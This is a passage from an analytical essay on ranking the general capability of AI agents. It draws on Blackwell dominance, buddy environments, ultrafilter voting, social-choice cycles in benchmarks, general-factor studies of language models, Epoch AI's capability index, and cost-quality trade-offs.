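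The chess example shows that people are far from the best possible at one task, but generality is about how many tasks an agent can handle. Someone could be mediocre at everything and still be very general. Hassabis's point about inventing chess addresses breadth more directly. Goldfeder and colleagues answer him better when they argue that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true of every physical system, however, so it gives no reason to call people more specialised than anything else.

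Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. The argument works if every task gets an equal share and nothing learned for one task helps with another. Without equal shares, a system could use half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on, and still do well on the most important tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can also do harm when they compete. How often each happens depends on the actual tasks and can't be derived from the no-free-lunch theorems. When all problems are weighted equally, the theorems imply that specialists do no better on average than generalists.

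Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and made large gains because it was designed for that task. They doubt that one AI could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialists could, unless it contained specialised parts. That exception is large, because someone comparing agents from the outside has no reason to care whether a general agent is made up of specialists.

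Goldfeder and colleagues then test seven definitions of AGI or intelligence. They require a definition to be achievable, consistent in its use of "general", and possible to assess. Four definitions, including Chollet's, fail on consistency because they call human abilities general or cover only selected tasks. Two fail because no system with finite resources could meet them. One of these is Legg and Hutter's. That verdict seems unfair, since Legg and Hutter proposed a scale on which an agent can score low, not a target it must reach. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, fails because the list of tasks to test would keep growing. The table lists the same wording under another source, where it fails on consistency.

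They propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Unlike Chollet, they do not want to use human performance as the benchmark. They would instead measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which they hope will spare researchers from testing an endless list of skills one by one.

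But ranking machines by learning speed requires a set of tasks as much as ranking them by skill does. Suppose one machine learns to fold laundry in 10 hours and to predict protein shapes in 40, while another needs 20 hours for each. With equal weights, the second machine is faster, at an average of 20 hours against 25. If laundry has more than two-thirds of the weight, the first is faster. The no-free-lunch theorem for search also applies to speed, measured as the number of tries an algorithm needs to find the best value. Averaged over all possible functions, no algorithm needs fewer tries than any other.

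Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have utility, which excludes endless useless ones. They leave utility undefined, mention economic value and social agreement as options, and regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. That may be true of their argument that AI should specialise, but ranking two systems that each learn some things faster depends mostly on how utility is defined. The part of the definition about human tasks is easier to apply because it requires a system to overtake people at every one of them, so it needs a list of tasks but no weights.

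## Comparing agents without a score, by dominance and by voting

Comparing agents by dominance requires no weights but leaves most pairs unranked. The statistician David Blackwell showed that some comparisons hold whatever the goal, though he was comparing sources of information rather than agents.

### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a fire detector gives the right reading 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is a fire. Its owner can make it less accurate by tossing two coins after each reading and reversing the reading if both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time. The final reading is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 percent of the time. The owner can therefore do anything that the owner of a 70 percent detector can do, for any purpose. Statisticians call the worse signal a *garbling* of the better one, which is a copy with added noise that does not depend on whether there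 is a fire.

According to Blackwell's theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. "Every decision-maker" covers all objectives, all sets of available actions and all prior beliefs. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved this for two possible states of the world, such as fire and no fire, and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general result and extended it to sources with infinitely many possible readings.

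A garbled copy clearly can't be better than the original. The other half of the theorem is harder, and Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves it with a game. One player picks a plan for acting on the worse source's readings. The other picks a way of garbling the better source, trying to make the plan work at least as well with the garbled readings. If the better source is at least as good for everyone, the second player can find such a garbling for any single plan. A standard theorem about such games then guarantees that one garbling works for every plan. This garbling must reproduce the worse source exactly, because if it gave some reading too often in some state, the first player could choose a plan that loses only on that reading in that state.

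The table compares four detectors, assuming that before the reading a fire is as likely as not.

| Detector | Alarms if there is a fire | Alarms if there is no fire | Chance of fire after an alarm | Chance of fire after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 70 percent right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Never misses a fire | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Never raises a false alarm | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

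Adding noise can only move the last two columns towards the starting value of 0.5, so it can't turn the 70 percent detector into the 90 percent one. By Blackwell's test for detectors with two readings, one detector is better for everybody if the range between its last two numbers contains the other's range. The 90 percent detector's range, 0.10 to 0.90, contains the 70 percent detector's range, 0.30 to 0.70, so the 90 percent detector is better for everybody. But the ranges of the last two detectors, 0 to 0.67 and 0.33 to 1, only overlap, so neither is better for everybody.

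These two detectors come from an exercise in QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture. Suppose that leaving a burning building saves 4 units and leaving when there is no fire loses 1. The detector that never misses a fire is then worth 0.25 to its owner, who can safely stay when it is silent. The detector that never raises a false alarm is worth nothing, because its owner would leave even when it is silent, since the chance of fire is still one in three. If the payoffs change to a saving of 2 and a loss of 3, the first detector is still worth 0.25, but the second is now worth 0.5. A single score such as accuracy or average information would miss this reversal, because both detectors are right 75 percent of the time and both provide an average of 0.31 bits of information about the fire.

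Even the 90 percent detector is not better for everybody than the one that never misses. With the 90 percent detector, the chance of fire never drops below 10 percent, so someone who would leave at a 5 percent chance will leave whatever the detector shows and gains nothing from it.

Such orderings become more fragile when there are more than two states. Blackwell's example amounts to a detector that never goes off in clean air, goes off half the time in cooking smoke, and always goes off in a fire. It is better for everybody than a second detector that goes off 40, 50 and 60 percent of the time in these three states. But if the second detector goes off 51 percent of the time in cooking smoke instead of 50, neither is better for everybody, although the second is still nearly useless.

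The theorem can rank two agents without reference to their goals if both always make the best choice given what they know and differ only in how well they perceive the world. It assumes that both know their objective when they act and that the world responds to both in the same way, but neither condition is guaranteed for Legg and Hutter's agents.

### Buddy environments

The coin game from the opening section can illustrate the proof of Theorem 18, Leike and Hutter's result that no policy dominates another over all computable environments. A stubborn player always guesses one head. A flexible player guesses one for twenty rounds and then switches to whichever number has come up most often. If that number is two, the flexible player guesses two in round 21, and the players' guesses differ for the first time.

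Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for the stubborn player. It reproduces the same twenty results, then gives full reward forever to a player who guesses one in round 21 and no further reward to any other player. The stubborn player does better there, so the flexible player does not dominate. A buddy environment with the opposite rule keeps the stubborn player from dominating the flexible one.

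This works for any two policies that act differently after the same history, as long as later rewards still have some weight. The buddy environment is always computable, because a program for it only has to store a finite history and one action. It also needs only a finite number of internal states, so considering only finite-state environments would not exclude it. Even an agent that does nothing has buddy environments that prevent it from being dominated.

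The owner of the better fire detector could always imitate the owner of the worse one. The flexible player could also have guessed one in round 21, but couldn't have known that this environment would reward that guess.

Restricting the environments can restore dominance. In the opening table, C ranks last because only three tasks count. A less arbitrary restriction would exclude environments where an agent cannot recover from a mistake. Leike and Hutter mention one such class, ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can see the current state and, roughly speaking, no action makes any part of the environment permanently unreachable. In this class, an ideal Bayesian agent that plans further and further ahead eventually does as well as the best possible policy, even with a dogmatic prior.

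This can restore dominance if only the long run counts, though Leike and Hutter do not claim that it does. Suppose the only environments are coin games in which both coins are bent to the same unknown degree. In the long run, the stubborn player does as well as the flexible one if each coin lands heads between a third and two-thirds of the time, and worse otherwise, so the flexible player dominates. Over 100 rounds with fair coins, however, the flexible player will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from the first twenty results, and the stubborn player does slightly better on average. Counting only the long run also means that an agent that learns in ten rounds ties with one that needs ten million.

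### Environments as voters

Alexander keeps the full range of environments and treats each one as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it. This requires a rule for turning the votes into a result. Letting a single environment decide would be a poor rule, because any agent would then count as equal in intelligence to one that ignores everything it observes and happens to take the same actions in that environment.

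In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that good rules of this kind are hard to find when an election has at least three candidates. Alexander's elections have exactly three: "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". Arrow required a rule to produce a consistent ranking from any possible pattern of votes, to rank one candidate above another if all voters do, and to order any two candidates based only on how the voters order those two. With a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. Alexander notes a possible loophole, since the votes of environments in different elections are connected in ways that Arrow's theorem does not allow for, but doubts that anyone could easily exploit it.

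If there are infinitely many voters, rules without a dictator do exist. Peter Fishburn proved this, and Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann worked out what the rules look like, as Eastaugh (2023) explains in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*. Each rule corresponds to a list of winning blocs, groups of voters who get their way whenever they agree. The empty group never wins, and a winning bloc still wins if more voters join it. The voters shared by any two winning blocs also form a winning bloc. If all the voters are split into two groups, exactly one of them is a winning bloc. Mathematicians call such a list an *ultrafilter*.

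With finitely many voters, every ultrafilter has a dictator, the one voter who belongs to every winning bloc. The voters who belong to every winning bloc form a winning bloc themselves, so there must be at least one. There can't be two, because either the first alone or everyone else together would be a winning bloc, and each of those blocs leaves out one of the two. With infinitely many voters, winning blocs can keep shrinking without ever coming down to a single voter. An ultrafilter without a dictator is called *free*, and no finite group wins under it.

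Alexander lists infinitely many environments and picks an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of environments count as winning blocs. Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning bloc. This gives a total order with ties, without assigning scores. Any two agents can be compared because either the environments where A earns more, those where B earns more, or those where they tie must form a winning bloc. The order is also transitive. If A beats B in one winning bloc and B beats C in another, A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and these shared environments also form a winning bloc. Adding another agent never changes the order of the existing ones.

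### What the total order costs

Nobody can use this order in practice, because nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. Proofs that free ultrafilters exist need an assumption such as the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Eastaugh describes an infinite society that a computer can fully specify, but in which any rule that meets Arrow's conditions without a dictator would contain enough information to solve the halting problem. This is the problem of determining which programs eventually stop, and no program can solve it. In a sense, the dictator also remains. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) discusses "invisible" dictators, extra voters that mathematicians can add to the infinite list so that one of them always gets its way.

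Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence can't be defined, though we can still prove theorems about it. But a free ultrafilter would be of little use even if someone had one. People can only test an agent in finitely many environments, and no finite group of environments can decide the vote, so the test results would not affect the agent's rank.

The ranking also depends on the choice of ultrafilter, as much as the universal score depends on the choice of reference machine. If A earns more in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, either group could be the winning bloc. If the list includes all computable environments, any two agents that act differently will each earn more than the other in infinitely many of them. Either agent can then be ranked higher, because for each there is a free ultrafilter that makes the environments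 favoring it the winning bloc. Alexander accepts that the order depends on the voters and the ultrafilter, and suggests that different choices might measure different types of intelligence.

The votes also don't depend on margins, so earning 10,000 more than a rival in some environment helps an agent no more than earning 0.00001 more. Alexander replies that every environment has copies in which all the rewards are multiplied by 10,000 or by 0.00001. This is a good reason not to add up raw rewards from unrelated environments, but a less convincing reason to ignore margins when the rewards share a unit, such as money, and the user cares how much of it an agent earns.

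A team could act like Deep Blue if its first observation is a chessboard and like AlphaGo otherwise. Most people would call this team more capable than either program alone, but under Alexander's order it ties with one of them. This happens because either the environments that start with a chessboard form a winning bloc or all the others do, and throughout that bloc the team earns exactly what one of its members would. Alexander proves this for any team that acts like one member or the other from the point where its members first disagree. The theorem does not cover teams whose members exchange information or combine their work, and Alexander calls the kinds of teamwork it does cover narrow.

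In return, Alexander's order guarantees that better members make better teams, at least when the first observation determines which member acts. Average scores do not guarantee this. Suppose half the environments are of an even type and half of an odd type. X earns 0.4 in even environments and 0.9 in odd ones, and Y earns the reverse. Both average 0.65, so both beat a mediocre agent that earns 0.5 everywhere. But a team that acts as X in even environments and as Y in odd ones earns only 0.4, less than a team of two mediocre agents. Alexander's order avoids this by making only one of the two types decisive. If the even type is decisive, X ranks below the mediocre agent, so the team does not have two better members. Disregarding the other type seems a serious drawback, since the team's low average correctly reflects that both members were given the wrong job.

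### Risk as a hidden parameter

Alexander proves a theorem about agents that quit while they are ahead. A quitter acts like the original agent until its total reward reaches some level, such as 1, and then skips every turn for a reward of zero. If environments never give negative rewards, quitting can't increase the total, so the original agent never ranks below the quitter. The original may rank below the quitter if environments can give negative rewards.

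For example, suppose two agents each reach a total of 1 in each of ten equally weighted environments. One quits there. The other continues and ends with 4 in six environments and −2 in the other four. The agent that continues averages 1.6, against 1 for the quitter, and wins a vote among the environments by six to four. But its worst result is −2, while the quitter's is 1, so someone who had to avoid a loss would prefer the quitter.

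Alexander wants the ranking to depend on risk aversion because of cases like this. Risk aversion may have several dimensions, and Alexander expects it to be only one of many hidden parameters. Another is how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. Alexander uses the choice of ultrafilter to represent all these decisions, which keeps the definition short. But a cautious buyer would do better to state how much risk is acceptable than to look for an ultrafilter that reflects it.

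Comparisons that don't use ultrafilters can also involve an assumption about risk. A score based on expected reward, such as Legg and Hutter's, gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5 the same value as an even chance of 0 or 1.

### Voting over benchmarks

AI benchmarks have finitely many tasks and metrics, so the escape through infinitely many voters is not available. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) still applies voting theory to AI evaluation, treating agents as candidates and evaluation contexts as voters. Each context only has to supply a ranking or a set of pairwise comparisons, so evaluators don't need to convert different performance measures into a common unit. Instead, they choose a voting rule with the properties they want, such as ensuring that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on both sets together.

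The obvious rule, a majority vote between each pair of agents, can produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports cycles in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models in 57 subjects and records several metrics for each. Each metric counts as one voter. The table shows the paper's results for three older models in formal logic, with less time and shorter answers counted as better.

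| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Answer length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each wins by two votes to one, so no ranking agrees with all three results. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many sets of three metrics, so any particular set would not necessarily produce a cycle that often.

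Averaging each model's rank across the metrics rules out cycles, but adding another model can change the order of the others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way on high school world history, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank by one place without affecting GPT-3.5's. As a result, Claude-3-Opus fell from third overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

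Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic than these results might suggest. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible pattern of rankings, but real metrics tend to follow regular patterns. For example, majority voting works well when the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Small, fast models might be at one end and large, accurate ones at the other. A model between two others on this line can never be the worst of the three. The three models in the table cannot be arranged this way, because each comes last on some metric. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and the condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, about 41 percent.

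When votes form a cycle, evaluators can also give up on ranking the models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) draws on a voting method that assigns each candidate a probability of being chosen. In the formal logic cycle, each of the three models would get a probability of one third.

Voting still requires the benchmark's designers to decide which metrics get a vote. If they included two more measures of speed that ranked the three models in the same order as time does, Qwen1.5 would beat GPT-4 by three votes to two. The cycle would disappear, and the order would be Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4. Each metric gets one vote, so the designers determine how much weight a quality such as speed has when they choose which metrics to include.

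## Whether abilities rise and fall together in practice

The choice of which metrics to count matters only when they rank agents differently, as in the formal logic example, where the most accurate model was also the slowest. If the agents that do best on one task also tend to do best on the others, most reasonable weights give nearly the same order, and the dispute over weights matters much less. Whether abilities go together in this way is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied in people for more than a century.

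### The common factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when neither helps to predict the other. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains the positive correlations.

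Factor analysis tests whether one hidden quantity, the *common factor*, could account for the correlations between test scores. A test's *loading* is its correlation with that factor. If the factor is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. The table shows four of these tests.

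| | Word problems | Mathematics | US history | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Law and ethics | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1 |

For the first three tests, loadings of 0.83, 0.97 and 0.81 multiply in pairs to give the correlations between the tests. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, so the factor explains 69, 93 and 65 percent of the variation in these tests, or 76 percent on average.

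One factor can fit almost any three positive correlations, so the fourth test is needed to check whether one factor is enough. Law and ethics needs a loading of about 0.88 to match its correlations with the two mathematical tests. Its correlation with US history should then be about 0.71, but it is 0.95. History and law must have something in common that the mathematical tests lack, perhaps reading or general knowledge. Across all twelve tests, Ilić and Gignac likewise needed a smaller second factor for knowledge and reading, although a general factor explained 66 percent of the variation. In people, the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40 to 50 percent of the variation.

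A common factor does not prove that a single ability causes it. Godfrey Thomson, one of Spearman's critics, argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are 100 small, independent abilities, and each test score is the sum of a random 50. Two tests then share about 25 abilities, and their scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, close to the figure for human test scores. Factor analysis would find one factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test, although no general ability exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern, which even Thomson's followers accept, from the claim that one capacity causes it.

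The correlations between tests may be enough for ranking. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and two evaluators each average ten tests, with none in common. Their averages correlate at 10 × 0.5 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.91. If scores follow a bell curve, the evaluators rank about 86 percent of pairs in the same order. With a correlation of 0.73 between tests, the average that Ilić and Gignac found for language models, the figure is about 91 percent. Most disagreements are about pairs with similar scores, which are often the pairs a buyer is choosing between.

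### The common factor in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so the same change to a model may raise one ability and lower another. However, the sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted it rather poorly.

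The larger studies that followed mostly found one dominant dimension. Some used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used this method and found that a single component captured most of the differences between models from 21 families.

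Four studies add newer models or different tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses standard benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creative work. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published scores on 133 benchmarks, although most models have scores on only some of them. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) includes tests that imitate paid professional work.

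| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors, 33% by the largest |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
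| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% by one factor |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Over 90% by two factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% by one component |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but nearly all are well above the human figure. This may be partly because the tests are more alike than those given to people. Ilić and Gignac, for example, used no spatial tests. But they point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

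Models' scores on different benchmarks are related closely enough that Zeng and Papailiopoulos can predict a model's other scores from five benchmarks, with a typical error of about 4 points. That is accurate enough to tell roughly where a model stands, but not to rank two models that differ by 2 points.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds more dimensions. It uses eight factors, only one of which, for truthfulness and following instructions, rises noticeably with model size. Zhu notes that the number of factors depends on both the data and the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

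The strength of the correlations also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, but that does not help someone choose between two current models. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92 percent for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 onwards. A decline would fit the arrival of models specialised in reasoning, but the later group contained only four models.

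Krakauer also subtracts the first component, finds that the remaining scores are mostly negatively correlated, by −0.24 on average, and interprets this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the subtraction alone would produce almost exactly this average, because when five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, as they do here, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation of about −1/4. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative. Scores on hard mathematics and graduate-level science questions still rise and fall together, as do scores on simple word problems and programming.

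### How Epoch AI calculates its capabilities index

If one dimension captures most of the variation, it is natural to give each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

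where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI is steeper. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

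Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates or training costs. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the top or bottom are weak evidence of how capable a model is. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15 percent higher score does not mean that it is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At best the index is an interval scale like Celsius, and equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability only if the formula is correct.

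Because all slopes in the formula are positive, a model with a higher index should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. A pair like agents A and B, in which neither dominates the other, could then arise only by chance. A good fit to the data is evidence that such pairs are uncommon, but the index alone cannot identify them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index, then built from 39 benchmarks, matched the actual scores very well. But in a principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component captured only about half the variation. Models scored higher on a second component, of borderline statistical significance, if they were good at using computers and carrying out multi-step tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude and the five lowest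 were all from OpenAI, so a single number leaves out a difference between the two developers' models.

### Good at exams, worse at work

Much of the evidence for uneven ability comes from comparing exams with real work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, although models were already doing very well on many exams. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Fable and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

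A model may score high on an exam and low at work simply because the work is harder, so the gap alone does not count against a common factor. Under Epoch AI's formula, with ARC-AGI's slope, a model with an index of 150 should score 98 or 99 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 22 percent on one of difficulty 156. It would count against a common factor if one model scored higher than another on the exam but lower at work.

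The models Astra and Fable seem to differ in which abilities they are better at. Astra's best score on the games of ARC-AGI-3 was slightly higher than Fable's, yet Fable succeeds on about twice as many freelance projects. But both best scores were close to the maximum, where the test can hardly separate the models, and Fable was well ahead on the games with ARC Prize's standard software. The two models are therefore weak evidence that skill at the games and skill at freelance work diverge.

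Zhu tested the relation between exams and work more systematically. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools. They correlate with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they do not form a factor of their own. Three factors predicted scores on the work benchmarks slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by about 4 percent of the variance, but the single factor did better with some other prediction methods. The work benchmarks are easier to score automatically than a client's satisfaction with a freelance project, so they may miss some of what makes real work different from exams.

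Dhar and colleagues offer a clearer case of model rankings differing between tests, since the models with the highest ARC-AGI scores were not always the ones LMArena users preferred. This is still compatible with a strong common factor, because even two tests that correlate at 0.73 would rank about 24 percent of pairs in opposite orders, assuming normally distributed scores. The different rankings do show that neither test can replace the other for someone choosing among similar models.

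### One ability or a common cause

A common factor in language models' abilities could arise simply because the models differ in size, training data and release date, and newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, spelling, running speed and shoe size rise together because all three rise with age.

Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Release date explains part of the factor, but much of it remained when Krakauer and Zhu each corrected the scores for date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent in Krakauer's sample, and the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent in Zhu's.

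*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that correcting for model size lowered the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also argues that the dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the common variation, was mostly a proxy for size. In a statistical model that includes size and allows for scores flattening out near 0 and 100 percent, two large factors of 41 and 36 percent replaced it. But leaving size out of this statistical model gives almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent, so the division seems to come from how the scores are scaled rather than from size.

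Correcting for size also cannot settle whether there is a general ability. Larger training runs might strengthen one ability that every task uses, or thousands of separate abilities at once, as in Thomson's account. In either case, the correlations would shrink after the correction.

Epoch AI describes a similar choice between a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation. In the deep case, developers can only improve a single underlying ability, which raises scores on everything. In the contingent case, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the pattern it found in Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's focus on programming and agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy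 spending on specialised training data is further evidence for the contingent case, though training on one kind of task may improve others.

The distinction affects predictions about new tasks and new developers. A model that leads on today's tests will probably lead on an unfamiliar one if the explanation is deep, but its lead may not carry over to a task that nobody has trained for if the explanation is contingent. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general pattern. But outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model.

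Agents built very differently would probably not fit the same factor. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that language models look one-dimensional because they all began by learning to predict internet text. If ten programs like AlphaGo were each perfect at one of ten tasks and useless at the rest, any two tasks would have a correlation of −1/9, because success at one would guarantee failure at the other. A common factor found in one group of agents on one set of tests may not extend to a new kind of agent.

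Researchers have found a general factor in dogs, deer and orangutans as well as people, but each of these studies compares members of a single species, so the findings don't place a dog and a person on one scale. Comparing people with language models raises the same problem. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. Since the person does better on one test and the model on the other, a single capability number for each can't account for both results, and ranking them overall still requires deciding how much each test should count.

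## Cost against quality

Choosing a single task avoids weighing one test against another, but how two systems rank can still depend on what each attempt costs, how long the user can wait and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose system X succeeds at a task 85 percent of the time and costs $10 a try, while system Y succeeds 65 percent of the time and costs $1.

A user who gets one try and values a success at v dollars can expect to gain 0.85v − 10 from X and 0.65v − 1 from Y. X is better if a success is worth more than $45, and neither system is worth running if a success is worth less than $1.54.

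If each wrong answer also costs the user h dollars, X is better when v + h is more than 45. So a user who values a success at only $20 should still choose X if a wrong answer costs $30.

Suppose the user can check answers for free. If each try succeeds or fails independently of the last, rerunning Y until it succeeds costs an average of $1/0.65 = $1.54 per success, compared with $11.76 for X. But if Y always fails on the same 35 percent of tasks, rerunning it adds cost without solving any more of them. The table shows success rates and average costs per task in both cases. The last row is for using X only where Y has failed, and its right-hand figures assume that X can solve every task that Y can.

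| Strategy | Independent failures: success | Cost | Same failures every time: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y once | 65% | $1.00 | 65% | $1.00 |
| Y up to twice | 88% | $1.35 | 65% | $1.35 |
| Y up to three times | 96% | $1.47 | 65% | $1.70 |
| X once | 85% | $10.00 | 85% | $10.00 |
| Y once, then X if Y fails | 95% | $4.50 | 85% | $4.50 |

With free checking, running X alone is a poor choice in both cases. If failures are independent, two tries of Y succeed more often for about a seventh of the price. If they are not, trying Y first and X only when Y fails gives the same 85 percent success rate for less than half the price. The user can also save time by running three tries of Y at once. This takes no longer than one try and still succeeds 96 percent of the time, but it costs $3 instead of the average of $1.47 for running them one at a time and stopping at the first success.

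However, checking is rarely free. If a person has to review every attempt and each review costs more than $28.25, X becomes cheaper per success than repeated tries of Y, because X needs fewer reviews.

### The cost-quality frontier

A system is on the *cost-quality frontier* if no other system dominates it on cost and quality. For users who get one try and can't check the answer, X and Y are both on the frontier, so dominance alone doesn't rank one above the other. A system that succeeds 60 percent of the time for $2 is not on the frontier, because Y is cheaper and better.

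Users can also mix systems. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) explains that choosing randomly between two agents can give any balance of cost and accuracy on the straight line between them, depending on the probability of choosing each. Sending half the tasks to X and half to Y gives 75 percent success at $5.50. A system with 70 percent success at $6 would be on the frontier if users could choose only one system, but the mixture succeeds more often and costs less.

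The line from Y to X rises by 20 percentage points for an extra $9, so each additional success costs $45. X is also the better choice for a single try once a success is worth more than $45. Users can read from the frontier how much each improvement costs, but they have to decide whether it is worth that much to them.

### What leaderboards with costs have found

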